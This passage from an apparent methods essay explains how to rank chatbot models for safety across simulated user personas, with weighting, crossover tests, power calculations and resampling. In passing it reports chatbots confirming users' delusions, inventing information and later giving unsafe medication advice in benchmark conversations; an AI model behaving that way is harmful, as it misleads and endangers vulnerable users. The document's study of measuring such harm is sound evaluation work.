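| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

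The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users show more than one sign, so the share with at least one could be between 0.15 and 0.37 percent.

OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates that may change materially. Because the groups are so rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can inflate the estimates. If the detector for psychosis and mania flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages, false alarms alone would account for the whole 0.01 percent.

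Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no new percentages. At the 2025 rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A second source is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The first screening step missed just over 10 percent of the relevant conversations, which would have made this figure slightly too low.

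They also found that 0.076 percent of conversations had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made something up. It would be a mistake to use this figure as the share of deluded users, even though it is very close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because it leaves out deluded users whom Claude handled well and includes people without delusions who received invented information. It is closer to that share multiplied by a harm rate, and would change if the model improved.

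Figures for one product may not suit another. Software development makes up about 40 percent of the Claude conversations, but coding help accounts for only 4.6 percent of ChatGPT requests, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The categories and dates don't match exactly, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The fall in writing requests also shows how quickly the mix can change within one product.

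Chat topics are weak evidence of who is asking. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report based on a document shared by an OpenAI employee. According to the report, nearly half of the life-advice chats concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, but someone asking about a relationship may be well or in crisis.

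### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI counts users and messages, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and the three units can give very different shares. A single worrying message is enough to put someone in the weekly user count. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations of ten messages in a week, and one person sends three messages with signs of psychosis in one conversation. That person is 0.1 percent of users, but the conversation is 0.01 percent of conversations and the three messages are 0.003 percent of messages. The period matters too, since someone who has one bad week in a year appears in only one weekly count that year.

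The weights in a persona test should be shares of conversations, which OpenAI's post doesn't give. If affected users have about as many conversations as other users, and their conversations are about as long, the share for psychosis and mania should be between 0.01 and 0.07 percent. It could be higher if affected users use the chatbot much more than others.

If all harmful conversations count equally, the choice of unit doesn't change the ranking of A and B, because both figures are far below the reversal point of 4.76 percent deluded users. But if a harmful conversation with a deluded user counts a hundred times as much as any other, the reversal point falls to about 0.05 percent. A then ranks higher if deluded users have a share of 0.01 percent, and B ranks higher if they have 0.07 percent, so an evaluator who used OpenAI's figure for the wrong unit would pick the wrong model.

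### Replaying real traffic

A company with access to its own logs can sample real conversations instead of writing personas and choosing weights. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and deleted everything after each message in its conversation. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply, and another model checked that reply for a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with that misbehaviour was their forecast of its rate after release.

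In persona-test terms, this gives the new model's aggregate harm rate under the user mix in the old model's traffic. Because the sample is uniform over messages, long conversations count for more than short ones. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and they excluded temporary chats, business customers, programming traffic and any conversation with an attached file. People discussing something sensitive may be more likely to use a temporary chat, so the sample may contain too few of them.

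Results from Williams and colleagues suggest that realistic traffic helps to rank two models correctly. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour that changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. On the 13 comparisons where they could try both methods, replayed traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which it selects because they caused misbehaviour before, got 7 right, about as many as expected by chance. The mix may not be the only reason for this gap, since prompts selected because an earlier model misbehaved on them could make that model look worse than its successor.

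They also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, this older traffic correctly predicted which of two models would do better. That is better than chance, and outsiders can use the data, but more than a third of the predictions were wrong.

Recent traffic can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. They advise treating the forecasts as conditional on the traffic sampled. The largest forecast errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. In the worst case, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the real rate was 35.2. Without such differences, the largest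 error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying traffic tests a ranking against only one plausible mix of users, so it doesn't show whether a nearby mix would reverse the order. The replayed sample also contains few messages from rare types of users. At OpenAI's estimated rate, only about ten of every 100,000 sampled messages would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling when averaging. An evaluator who oversampled by type of user would have a harm rate for each type and could weight those rates to match any mix.

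### Equal weights depend on the list of personas

Evaluators without usage data tend to use equal weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, describe the same practice in country rankings and attribute it to a lack of guidance on the right weights. They consider equal weights broadly defensible if readers also learn how much the ranking depends on them.

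With personas, equal weights have a further problem, because the result depends on how many personas the testers write for each type of user. In the invented example, with one persona of each type, equal weighting puts B ahead. Suppose the testers replace the general user with n separate personas, such as a programmer, a cook and a student, and that A is 1 point safer than B with each of them. Under equal weights, A is ahead only if

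$$-n - 2 + 20 < 0$$

The models tie with 18 general personas, and A moves ahead with 19. If the testers split the deluded user into two personas, one who feels persecuted and one with grandiose beliefs, it would take 39 general personas to put A ahead. None of these changes affects how either model behaves.

Testers looking for failures have good reason to write many personas for risky users and few for ordinary ones. All 30 profiles in Weilnhammer and colleagues' main audit, for example, have a psychological vulnerability. But weighting every persona equally assumes that a group's share of users matches its share of the personas. In the three-persona example, the assumed share of deluded users is about 480 times OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania.

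Copying a persona never changes which model dominates, so dominance doesn't have this weakness. Testers could also weight broad groups equally and then divide each group's weight among its personas. Extra cooks and programmers would then make no difference, but the result would still depend on how the testers defined the groups.

### Checking the corners

The easiest way to build a plausible set is to choose a minimum and a maximum for each persona's share. The set contains every mix that stays within these limits and adds up to 100 percent. It usually has infinitely many mixes, but an evaluator only needs to check its corners. Because the gap between two models is linear in the mix, one can start from any mix in the set and move in a straight line that never increases the leader's lead until reaching a limit, then move along that limit in the same way, and continue until reaching a corner.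 The lead at that corner is no larger than at the starting mix, so a model that is ahead at every corner is ahead everywhere in the set.

If the maximum is 4 percent deluded users, the set has four corners, where deluded users make up either 0 or 4 percent and all other users are either general or distressed. A leads B by 1 and 2 points at the two corners without deluded users, and by 0.16 and 1.12 points at the two with 4 percent. A therefore wins throughout the set, which agrees with the reversal point of 4.76 percent deluded users.

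For a general chatbot like ChatGPT, a limit of 4.76 percent looks safe. The true share of users with apparent mental health emergencies could be that high only if OpenAI's detector missed more than 98 percent of them. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent of users is correct, those users would each need to have about 71 times as many conversations as other users to account for 4.76 percent of conversations. However, OpenAI's figure covers apparent mental health emergencies, so milder delusional beliefs could be much more common.

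The same evidence is of little use for a companion app, whose users may be lonelier or more troubled. The following table compares a general chatbot with a companion app, using invented limits for the share of users in each group. For the chatbot, 0.01 to 2 percent of users are deluded and 0.1 to 10 percent are distressed. For the companion app, 1 to 10 percent are deluded and 10 to 40 percent are distressed.

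| Product | Deluded | Distressed | General | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.89% | A by 1.00 point |
| General chatbot | 0.01% | 10% | 89.99% | A by 1.10 |
| General chatbot | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% | A by 0.58 |
| General chatbot | 2% | 10% | 88% | A by 0.68 |
| Companion app | 1% | 10% | 89% | A by 0.89 |
| Companion app | 1% | 40% | 59% | A by 1.19 |
| Companion app | 10% | 10% | 80% | B by 1.00 |
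| Companion app | 10% | 40% | 50% | B by 0.70 |

A's lead holds for the general chatbot but is fragile for the companion app.

Listing every corner is impractical when there are many personas. If each of 30 personas can have anything from half to one and a half times an equal share, the set has about 155 million corners. A quick way to find the worst one is to start every persona at its minimum share, then distribute the remainder, filling each persona to its maximum in turn, beginning with the one for which the leader compares worst. In this example, the 15 personas least favourable to the leader get 5 percent each and the others get 1.67 percent each.

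Other kinds of evidence fit into the same test. An evaluator may know that between 10 and 25 percent of users are teenagers, or that more people think about suicide than plan it. These limits involve several personas at once, so the quick method may not work, but a linear program will find the worst mix:

$$\max_w \sum_k w_k d_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1 \quad \text{and the limits on the shares}$$

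Each $d_k$ is the leader's harm rate minus its rival's. If the maximum is negative, the leader is safer under every mix in the set. If it is positive, the solution is a mix that reverses the order, and the evaluator can ask whether a real product might have such users. As with dominance, testing each pair of neighbouring models is enough to test a whole ranking.

### Choosing the minimum and maximum

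Seth and McGillivray developed this kind of set for country rankings. They criticise the contamination method of Foster and colleagues because people may find it hard to put a number on their confidence in the starting weights. They also think testing all possible weights goes too far, because it includes weightings that ignore every dimension except one. They propose that people agree on the lowest and highest weight any dimension may have.

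They derive the corners for any such pair of limits. With three dimensions, a minimum of 1/6 and a maximum of 1/2, the corners are the six orderings of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With only the minimum of 1/6, there are three corners, each giving one dimension 2/3 and the other two 1/6. Setting only a minimum produces the same set as contamination around equal weights, so someone who struggles to choose ε can choose a minimum weight instead.

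A common minimum makes sense for health, education and income, since few people would want a development index that ignores one of them, but it makes much less sense for types of user. In the invented example, a minimum of 1/6 would mean that at least one user in six is deluded. B is ahead in every mix allowed by a common minimum above 8.7 percent, including this one. An evaluator who borrowed this rule from economics could therefore call B's lead robust after considering only unrealistic mixes.

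Seth and McGillivray's more flexible versions are a better fit. One gives each dimension its own limits, as in the table of two products. The minimums can't add up to more than 100 percent, and the maximums can't add up to less. Some limits also imply others. If at most 2 percent of users are deluded and at most 10 percent are distressed, at least 88 percent must be general users.

Another version uses only the order of the weights, which suits an evaluator who knows which users are more common but has no figures. Suppose general users are at least as common as distressed users, who are at least as common as deluded ones. The corners are then all general users, an even split between general and distressed users, and equal shares of all three. A leads by 1 point at the first corner and 1.5 points at the second, but B leads by 5.67 points at the third. The order alone doesn't settle this comparison,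 so the evaluator also needs a maximum share for deluded users.

### Counting how often each model comes first

Another approach is to try many mixes and count how often each model ranks first. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced this idea, called stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, for groups that have to choose between options but can't or won't state how much each criterion matters. For each option, the method finds the weights that would make it the best. *SMAA-2*, a later extension, finds the weights that would put each option at each rank.

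An evaluator can sample mixes evenly by drawing one random number per persona from an exponential distribution and dividing each number by the sum. The invented example gives the following shares of mixes.

| Model | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.4% | 86.6% | 0% |
| B | 86.6% | 13.4% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row correctly shows that C is always worst. The other two rows make B look like the obvious choice, but only because sampling mixes evenly seldom produces ones with few deluded users, and A is best in all of those. On average, a third of the users in a sampled mix are deluded. Only 9.3 percent of samples have fewer than 4.76 percent deluded users, and about one in 700 has as few as OpenAI's 0.07 percent.

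The count also depends on the persona list, just as equal weighting does. If the testers replace the one general user with 19 general users who have the same harm rates, B's share of first places drops from 86.6 to 36 percent.

Treating B's 86.6 percent as the probability that B is safer assumes that all mixes are equally likely. The final results are therefore easy to misinterpret, although *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a page on using the method to weigh the benefits and risks of medicines, describes them as simple to interpret.

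Looking at the mixes in which each model wins is more informative, and is what Lahdelma and colleagues intended. Across the samples where B comes first, the average mix is 32 percent general, 30 percent distressed and 38 percent deluded users. Where A comes first, it is 44 percent general, 53 percent distressed and 4 percent deluded. Anyone familiar with the product can see that 38 percent is an unrealistically high share of deluded users.

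An evaluator with some information about users can sample only the plausible mixes. *Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2010) describes a family of methods for decisions with uncertain, imprecise or partly missing information. When the mixes are limited to those plausible for the general chatbot, A comes first in every sampled mix. For the companion app, A comes first in 55 percent of mixes and B in 45 percent.

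### Worst case or probability?

The corner check gives a worst-case answer, so the evaluator only has to defend the limits, not say which mixes inside them are more likely. But a small change to a limit can change the verdict. If at most 5 percent of the companion app's users are deluded, A is ahead in every mix in the set. If that maximum rises to 6 percent, the ranking becomes fragile, even though A still comes first in 96 percent of evenly sampled mixes.

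Sampling reflects such changes gradually, but it requires a probability for every mix, and there is rarely much evidence for those probabilities. The 55 percent figure for the companion app is based on the assumption that a share of deluded users between 1 and 2 percent is as likely as one between 9 and 10 percent. It would also be reasonable to assume that a share between 1 and 2 percent is as likely as one between 4 and 8 percent, because each range is a doubling. With the same limits, A then ranks first in about 77 percent of mixes.

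It therefore makes sense to check the corners first. If they all give the same ranking, so does every probability distribution over the set, and there is no need to decide which distribution is right. If the rankings differ, sampling is useful because it can show whether the order reverses in half the set or only a small part of it.

Even then, counting how often each model comes first leaves out how much safer the winner is. Suppose an app has only deluded and general users, with a 70 percent chance that 1 percent are deluded and a 30 percent chance that 15 percent are. A is safer by 0.79 points if the share is 1 percent, and B is safer by 2.15 points if it is 15 percent. B's expected harm rate is therefore 0.09 points lower than A's, even though A has a 70 percent chance of being safer.

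## Can a real crossing be told from sampling noise?

Persona tests often run too few conversations to tell a real crossing from sampling noise. Every harm rate in the table is an estimate, and even two identical models will rarely get the same results, so with each persona one of them will look safer by chance. If there are no ties, they will appear to cross 75 percent of the time with three personas and 94 percent of the time with five.

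Suppose testers run models A, B and C through 18 conversations with each persona, the number each chatbot had per vulnerability in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit. A and B really cross, while A is safer than C with every persona. The results will show A and B crossing about 55 percent of the time, and A and C crossing about 41 percent of the time. An observed crossing is therefore very weak evidence of a real one.

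Even the 20-point gap with deluded users is hard to distinguish from sampling noise at this sample size. Its standard error is about 15 points, so the gap is 1.3 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 required at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### How many conversations it takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For two models with harm rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and an average rate of $\bar p$, the number of conversations each model needs for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level is

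$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

| Persona | A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| Distressed | 6% | 8% | 2,554 |
| Deluded | 40% | 20% | 82 |

The gap between the models is so large with the deluded persona that 82 conversations are enough to detect it, but they can only show that B is safer with deluded users. To establish a crossing, the evaluator must also show that A is safer with at least one of the other personas, and testing either of them takes well over 2,000 conversations per model. The ordinary user requires the most conversations because that user is seldom harmed.

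If the tests with deluded users and with general users each have 80 percent power, the chance that both detect a difference is only 64 percent. Adding conversations with deluded users raises that chance with the least extra sampling, because that test needs fewer conversations. With 188 conversations per model, the test with deluded users has 99 percent power, and about 2,370 per model with general users then bring the chance of detecting both differences to 80 percent.

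More conversations don't reduce every kind of error. A judge's bias towards one model, for example, remains however many transcripts it scores.

### The Gail-Simon test

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. They call a real change in the direction of the treatment's effect a qualitative or crossover interaction. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for it in 1985, and it can be applied directly to two models compared across a set of personas.

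The test starts from the assumption that there is no crossing. For each persona, the evaluator divides the difference in harm rates, $d_k$, by its standard error, $s_k$, and squares the result. The squares go into two separate sums, one for the personas with which A did better and one for those with which B did better:

$$Q_A = \sum_{d_k<0}\left(\frac{d_k}{s_k}\right)^2 \qquad Q_B = \sum_{d_k>0}\left(\frac{d_k}{s_k}\right)^2$$

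The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two. A crossing needs evidence in both directions, so a huge $Q_B$ can't make up for a tiny $Q_A$. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual page for a statistics program, gives the p-value as

$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{K-1} \binom{K-1}{h}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{K-1} P(\chi^2_h > Q)$$

Here $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom. The formula describes the case where false alarms are most likely when there is no real crossing. In that case, one model is far safer with one persona and the two models are exactly equal with the other K − 1, so each of those personas has an even chance of making the other model look safer.

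Setting p to 0.05 gives the value that Q has to exceed.

| Personas | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value of Q | 2.71 | 4.23 | 5.43 | 6.50 | 12.60 |

Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* that, with two personas, the test finds a crossing when the two differences have opposite signs and both are significant. To be significant, a difference must be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, a threshold whose square is 2.71.

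The next table shows the test results for A and B with 100 and with 1,000 conversations per model and persona, assuming the measured harm rates equal the true ones.

| Persona | A minus B | Squared standardised difference, 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −1 point | 0.34 | 3.39 |
| Distressed | −2 points | 0.31 | 3.08 |
| Deluded | +20 points | 10.0 | 100 |
| $Q_A$ | | 0.65 | 6.47 |
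| $Q_B$ | | 10.0 | 100 |

With 100 conversations, Q is 0.65, far below the threshold of 4.23, and the p-value is 0.39. With 1,000, Q is 6.47 and the p-value is 0.015, so the test detects the crossing. It can do so even though neither of A's two advantages reaches 1.96 standard errors by itself, because it adds them together. The test needs roughly 1,100 conversations per model and persona for 80 percent power.

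The standard errors are unreliable when harm is very rare. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of producing no harmful conversations in 100, and its estimated standard error is then zero. If neither model produces any, the standardised difference is undefined. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, cite a warning that the published critical values may not be appropriate for small samples.

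Gail and Simon's example compared two drug combinations for breast cancer in four groups of patients. One combination had the higher three-year disease-free survival in one group, by 16.3 percentage points, and the other did better in the remaining three. The smaller sum is 4.28, below the 5.43 needed for significance with four groups. Held (2024) provides a short function for repeating the calculation in *R/gailSimon.R*. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) lists the same trial's results as relative hazards instead of three-year survival. With those figures, the smaller sum is 6.52, which is significant. Whether a borderline crossing is significant can therefore depend on how the evaluator measures harm.

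Whether a crossing can be told from noise can also depend on the test. For the survival figures, Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, report a p-value of 0.0877 with the Gail-Simon test and 0.0403 with a newer one. The newer test, from *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), calculates a one-sided p-value for each group in the direction the data favour and doubles it to correct for choosing the direction that way. It then combines the p-values separately for each direction and reports the larger of the two combined values.

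The newer test is sometimes worse than the older one. For A and B with 1,000 conversations per cell, the version Heller and Solari used gives a p-value of 0.079, compared with 0.015 from Gail and Simon's test. The Heller and Solari version gives a larger p-value here because it depends mostly on the clearest single result in each direction, and A has two modest advantages but no clear one. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the data, since trying both and reporting the smaller p-value would produce too many false crossings.

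### An interaction is easier to find than a crossing

An ordinary interaction test, like the F-test in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, looks only for uneven gaps. The version in *A U-statistic-based test of treatment effect heterogeneity* (2020) compares each gap with their average $\bar d$, giving more weight to the precise ones:

$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(d_k-\bar d)^2}{s_k^2}$$

If all the true gaps are equal, H follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

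With 100 conversations per cell, the comparison of A and B gives evidence of an interaction (H = 10.6, p = 0.005), but the Gail-Simon test detects no crossing. The evidence of an interaction is stronger for B and C (H = 12.7, p = 0.002), yet B is safer than C with all three personas.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the units, as it can on the severity scale. Suppose one model has harm rates of 1 and 20 percent with two personas, and another has 2 and 40 percent. The gap between the models grows from 1 percentage point to 20, which is an interaction, but the ratio is one half with both personas, which is not. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* raises this complication for medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

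Boos and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients and six patterns of real crossing. The ordinary interaction test detected an interaction in 77 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the pattern. The Gail-Simon test detected the crossing in only 4 to 76 percent. It did worst when there was a large effect in one direction and many small effects in the other, which is much like the pattern of differences between A and B.

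They also warn that after finding a significant interaction, researchers test for a crossing, fail to find one and conclude that the variation doesn't matter. In chatbot safety, this mistake would mean declaring that a ranking holds under any user mix because the test was too small to detect a crossing.

Adding personas can make a real crossing harder to tell from sampling noise. In simulations in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024), the Gail-Simon test lost power when the number of subgroups rose from 20 to 50. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more about crossings by testing a few personas thoroughly than by testing thirty with a handful of conversations each, as long as those few include the users who might change the ranking.

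### Showing that one model dominates

To show that A dominates C, the evaluator needs evidence that A is safer with every persona, and failing to find a crossing doesn't provide it. The starting assumption is now that A is no safer than C with at least one persona, and the evaluator can reject it only if every one-sided test succeeds. Testing each persona at the 5 percent level is enough, however many personas there are, because a false claim of dominance requires an error on a persona with which A isn't safer.

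Requiring every test to succeed lowers the power. Three tests with 80 percent power each have a 51 percent chance of all succeeding. An 80 percent chance of showing that A dominates C takes about 940 conversations per model with general users, 890 with distressed users and 1,890 with deluded users, or about 3,700 per model in total. This time the deluded persona requires the most conversations, because the two models' rates, 40 and 45 percent, are close together and results vary most when rates are near 50 percent.

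Showing only that A is at most 2 points worse than C with every persona takes about 1,600 conversations per model, less than half as many as the stronger claim. If this weaker claim holds, A's aggregate harm rate is at most 2 points worse than C's under any mix, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. That is enough for a buyer who considers 2 points negligible.

Another compromise, from Heller and Solari, is to count the groups that favour each side without naming them all. They could say with 95 percent confidence that a modified school calendar improved achievement in between 10 and 53 of 56 schools. An evaluator could similarly report that A is safer with at least nine of twelve personas. This limits how many personas could cause a reversal, though it doesn't prove dominance.

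### Resampling the conversations

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking depends on which conversations the testers happened to run. For each model and persona, a program draws conversations at random from the actual ones, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It recalculates the harm rates, aggregates, ranks and reversal points from this sample, and repeats this several thousand times. Drawing within each persona keeps the user mix fixed, so the variation comes only from the conversations.

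If the models face the same scenarios, the program should draw scenarios and keep all the models' results for each one together. An unusually hard scenario then counts against every model. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) did this with eight models and 500 scripted conversations in which a seriously ill user plans to treat themselves and asks for medication advice. They ranked the models by the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later produced unsafe guidance. That share ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

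In Jamil and Schmitt's 5,000 resamples, 26 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order at least 95 percent of the time. The other two are probably the closest pairs, DeepSeek v4 Pro with Llama 4 Maverick (2.4 points apart) and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Mini (3.5 points). The resamples measure sampling error under the study's own mix of scenarios, 26 percent of which involve a patient with an added vulnerability such as pregnancy or kidney disease. A different share of such patients could still change the order.

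Reversal points are much less certain than ranks. With 1,000 conversations per cell, A and B swap ranks when deluded users make up 4.76 percent of a mix of general and deluded users, but the approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 9.7 percent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the 1-point gap between A and B with general users. Increasing the general-user sample to 10,000 conversations narrows the interval to 3.1 to 6.7 percent.

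Some resamples have no reversal point. In about 3 percent of those with 1,000 conversations per cell, B is also ahead with general users, so no mix of these two personas favours A. Dropping those resamples would make the interval look too precise, so the evaluator should report their share with the interval. Boos and colleagues had a similar problem with a ratio, the spread of treatment effects divided by the average effect. When the average could be zero, their interval had no upper limit.

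The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty about rare harm. If a model had no harmful conversations with a persona, no resample can contain any, so the bootstrap estimates the model's harm rate with that persona as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. After 100 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. An evaluator also shouldn't treat the share of resamples with a crossing as the probability that a crossing exists, because resamples from two identical models will often contain one.

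To account for uncertainty about the user mix, the evaluator can check every corner of the plausible set in each resample and count how often the leader stays ahead at all of them. Under the invented limits for a general chatbot, A's smallest lead over B at any corner is 0.58 points. With 1,000 conversations per cell, B is ahead at that corner in about 14 percent of resamples.

General users make up 97.9 percent of the mix at that corner and account for over 99 percent of the variance in A's lead. About 3,200 conversations with them would make the lead there significant. More conversations with deluded users would barely help. But no number of conversations would settle the order for the companion app, because the order itself differs from corner to corner.

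If an evaluator instead drew a random user mix for each resample and reported one overall percentage, that figure would combine sampling error, which shrinks with more testing, with uncertainty about the mix, which doesn't. A reader couldn't tell which to reduce.

### Comparing many models at once

Nine models form 36 pairs. If no pair really crosses, testing each at the 5 percent level could still produce up to 1.8 false crossings on average. Holm's procedure, one of several corrections that Heller and Solari review, keeps the chance of even one false result below 5 percent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, or 0.0014, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

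A and B's p-value of 0.015 would fail this test. The comparison would need about 1,700 conversations per cell just to reach the first threshold. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported crossings that are false. That suits an evaluator choosing pairs to retest, but a public claim that a named product is worse for vulnerable users should meet the stricter standard.

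Comparing fewer pairs also helps. A regulator interested in one product needs eight comparisons instead of 36. But it has to choose the product before seeing the results, because picking the most striking pair afterwards amounts to testing all of them. Likewise, keeping the same order in 95 percent of bootstrap resamples is a standard for one pair, not for the whole ranking.

### Borrowing strength from other personas

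When some personas have few conversations, an evaluator can use the others to steady the estimates. This is called partial pooling. It treats the true gaps between two models as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\omega$, and moves each measured gap towards the mean:

$$\tilde d_k = \frac{\omega^2 d_k + s_k^2\,\mu}{\omega^2 + s_k^2}$$

Pooling moves each gap towards the rest, moving noisier gaps further. This removes many false crossings, because an odd result from a few conversations ends up closer to the others.

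Pooling can also remove real crossings. Suppose A is typically 2 points safer than B, the gap varies across personas with a standard deviation of 5 points, and B is 20 points safer with deluded users. Pooling reduces B's lead with those users to 0.2 points if each model has 18 conversations, 6.5 points if each has 100, and 17 points if each has 1,000. The method is most biased for personas that are both unusual and poorly tested, which are often the reason for running the evaluation.

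Bayman and colleagues acknowledge that treating groups as similar in this way assumes that crossings are unlikely. They also describe Dixon and Simon's 1991 precaution of excluding from the pooling any group that was of special interest from the start. In a safety test, that would usually mean estimating results for suicidal or deluded users separately and collecting enough conversations with them to do so.

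A pooled model can give a more useful answer than a significance test. Bayman and colleagues reanalysed a trial of 1,001 patients who had brain surgery with or without cooling. With cooling, the share of patients with a good outcome rose from 57 to 69 percent among men and fell from 66 to 64 percent among women. The ordinary interaction test gave a p-value of 0.03, but the Gail-Simon test found no significant crossing. The Bayesian analysis raised the probability of a crossing from 16 to 64 percent. When Bayman and colleagues counted only effects of about 10 points or more in both directions, that probability fell to practically zero. An evaluator could set a similar threshold for harm rates, but it would have to be small for common personas, because A's 1-point advantage with general users is enough to decide the order under most realistic mixes.

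## What if the simulated users misstate the harm rates?

Changing the weights on the personas corrects the user mix but not any errors in the harm rates, which come from simulated users and an AI judge. If real distressed users come to harm twice as often as simulated ones, every aggregate that includes them is wrong. The order of the models may still be right, but that depends less on the size of the error than on whether it affects every model equally.

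### Which errors leave the order intact

Let $h_{mk}$ be model m's harm rate with real users of type k, and $\tilde h_{mk}$ the rate the test measures. Suppose the test distorts the rates for type k in the same way for every model, so that $\tilde h_{mk} = g_k(h_{mk})$ for some strictly increasing function $g_k$. Then every gap between two models keeps its sign, so if A dominates C in the measured table, it also dominates C with real users. Crossings survive for the same reason. This can fail if $g_k$ is not strictly increasing. For example, if the simulated users are so tough that two models fail in every conversation, the test shows a tie, whatever the gap is with real users.

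When models cross, the sizes of the gaps matter too. The simplest case is a scale error, where the test multiplies every model's rate with persona k by the same number $a_k$, so that $\tilde h_{mk} = a_k h_{mk}$. Substituting this into the real aggregate gives

$$\sum_k w_k\, h_{mk} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{a_k}\, \tilde h_{mk}$$

As with severity weights, the real order under the mix $w$ is therefore the same as the measured table's order under a different mix, with shares proportional to $w_k/a_k$. Overstating harm with one persona has the same effect on the order as assuming too many users of that type.

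Suppose the invented table overstates harm with general users tenfold, because the simulated users push for failures that ordinary users would never look for, but is correct for the other personas. The real rates with general users are then 0.1 percent for A and 0.2 percent for B. Under the 95/4/1 mix, the real aggregates are 0.735 percent for A and 0.710 percent for B, so B is slightly safer, but the measured rates make A look safer by 0.83 percentage points. To get the right order from the measured rates, we could weight them by a mix of about 66 percent general, 28 percent distressed and 7 percent deluded users. If the test overstated harm tenfold with every persona, the order wouldn't change.

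A fallible judge can cause a scale error. If it flags a share f of harmless conversations and misses a share q of harmful ones, the measured rate is

$$\tilde h = f(1-h) + (1-q)h = f + (1-f-q)\,h$$

If the judge has a false-alarm rate of $f$ and a miss rate of $q$, subtracting one model's measured rate from another's cancels the false-alarm term and leaves the true difference multiplied by $1-f-q$. With 5 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses, A's real rate of 1 percent with general users is measured as 5.75 percent, and B's 2 percent as 6.5 percent. Both measured rates are far too high, but A and B still swap places at the same user mix if the judge's error rates are the same for every persona and model.

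An error that differs between models can reverse any pair, even if one model dominates. Write $\tilde h_{mk} = h_{mk} + e_{mk}$. The measured gap between A and C is then

$$\tilde h_{Ak} - \tilde h_{Ck} = (h_{Ak} - h_{Ck}) + (e_{Ak} - e_{Ck})$$

In the invented table, A's harm rates are 2, 4 and 5 points lower than C's. If the test understates A's harm rate by 3 points more than C's with every persona, C is really safer with general users, and its aggregate harm rate under the 95/4/1 mix is 0.89 points lower than A's. Only a large enough lead protects against this kind of error. If the errors in the two models' harm rates differ by at most δ points with every persona, and the measured lead is more than δ points, the model with the measured lead is really safer.

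Errors in the harm rates can differ between models because the judge favours models from its own family, or because a simulated user behaves like a different person with each model. They can also differ even when the simulator and the judge treat every user correctly.

### A persona that hides two kinds of user

Models A and C have harm rates of 6 and 10 percent with the distressed persona. Suppose half of the distressed users the simulator plays talk openly about their problems and half hide them.

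| Distressed users (invented) | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2% | 12% |
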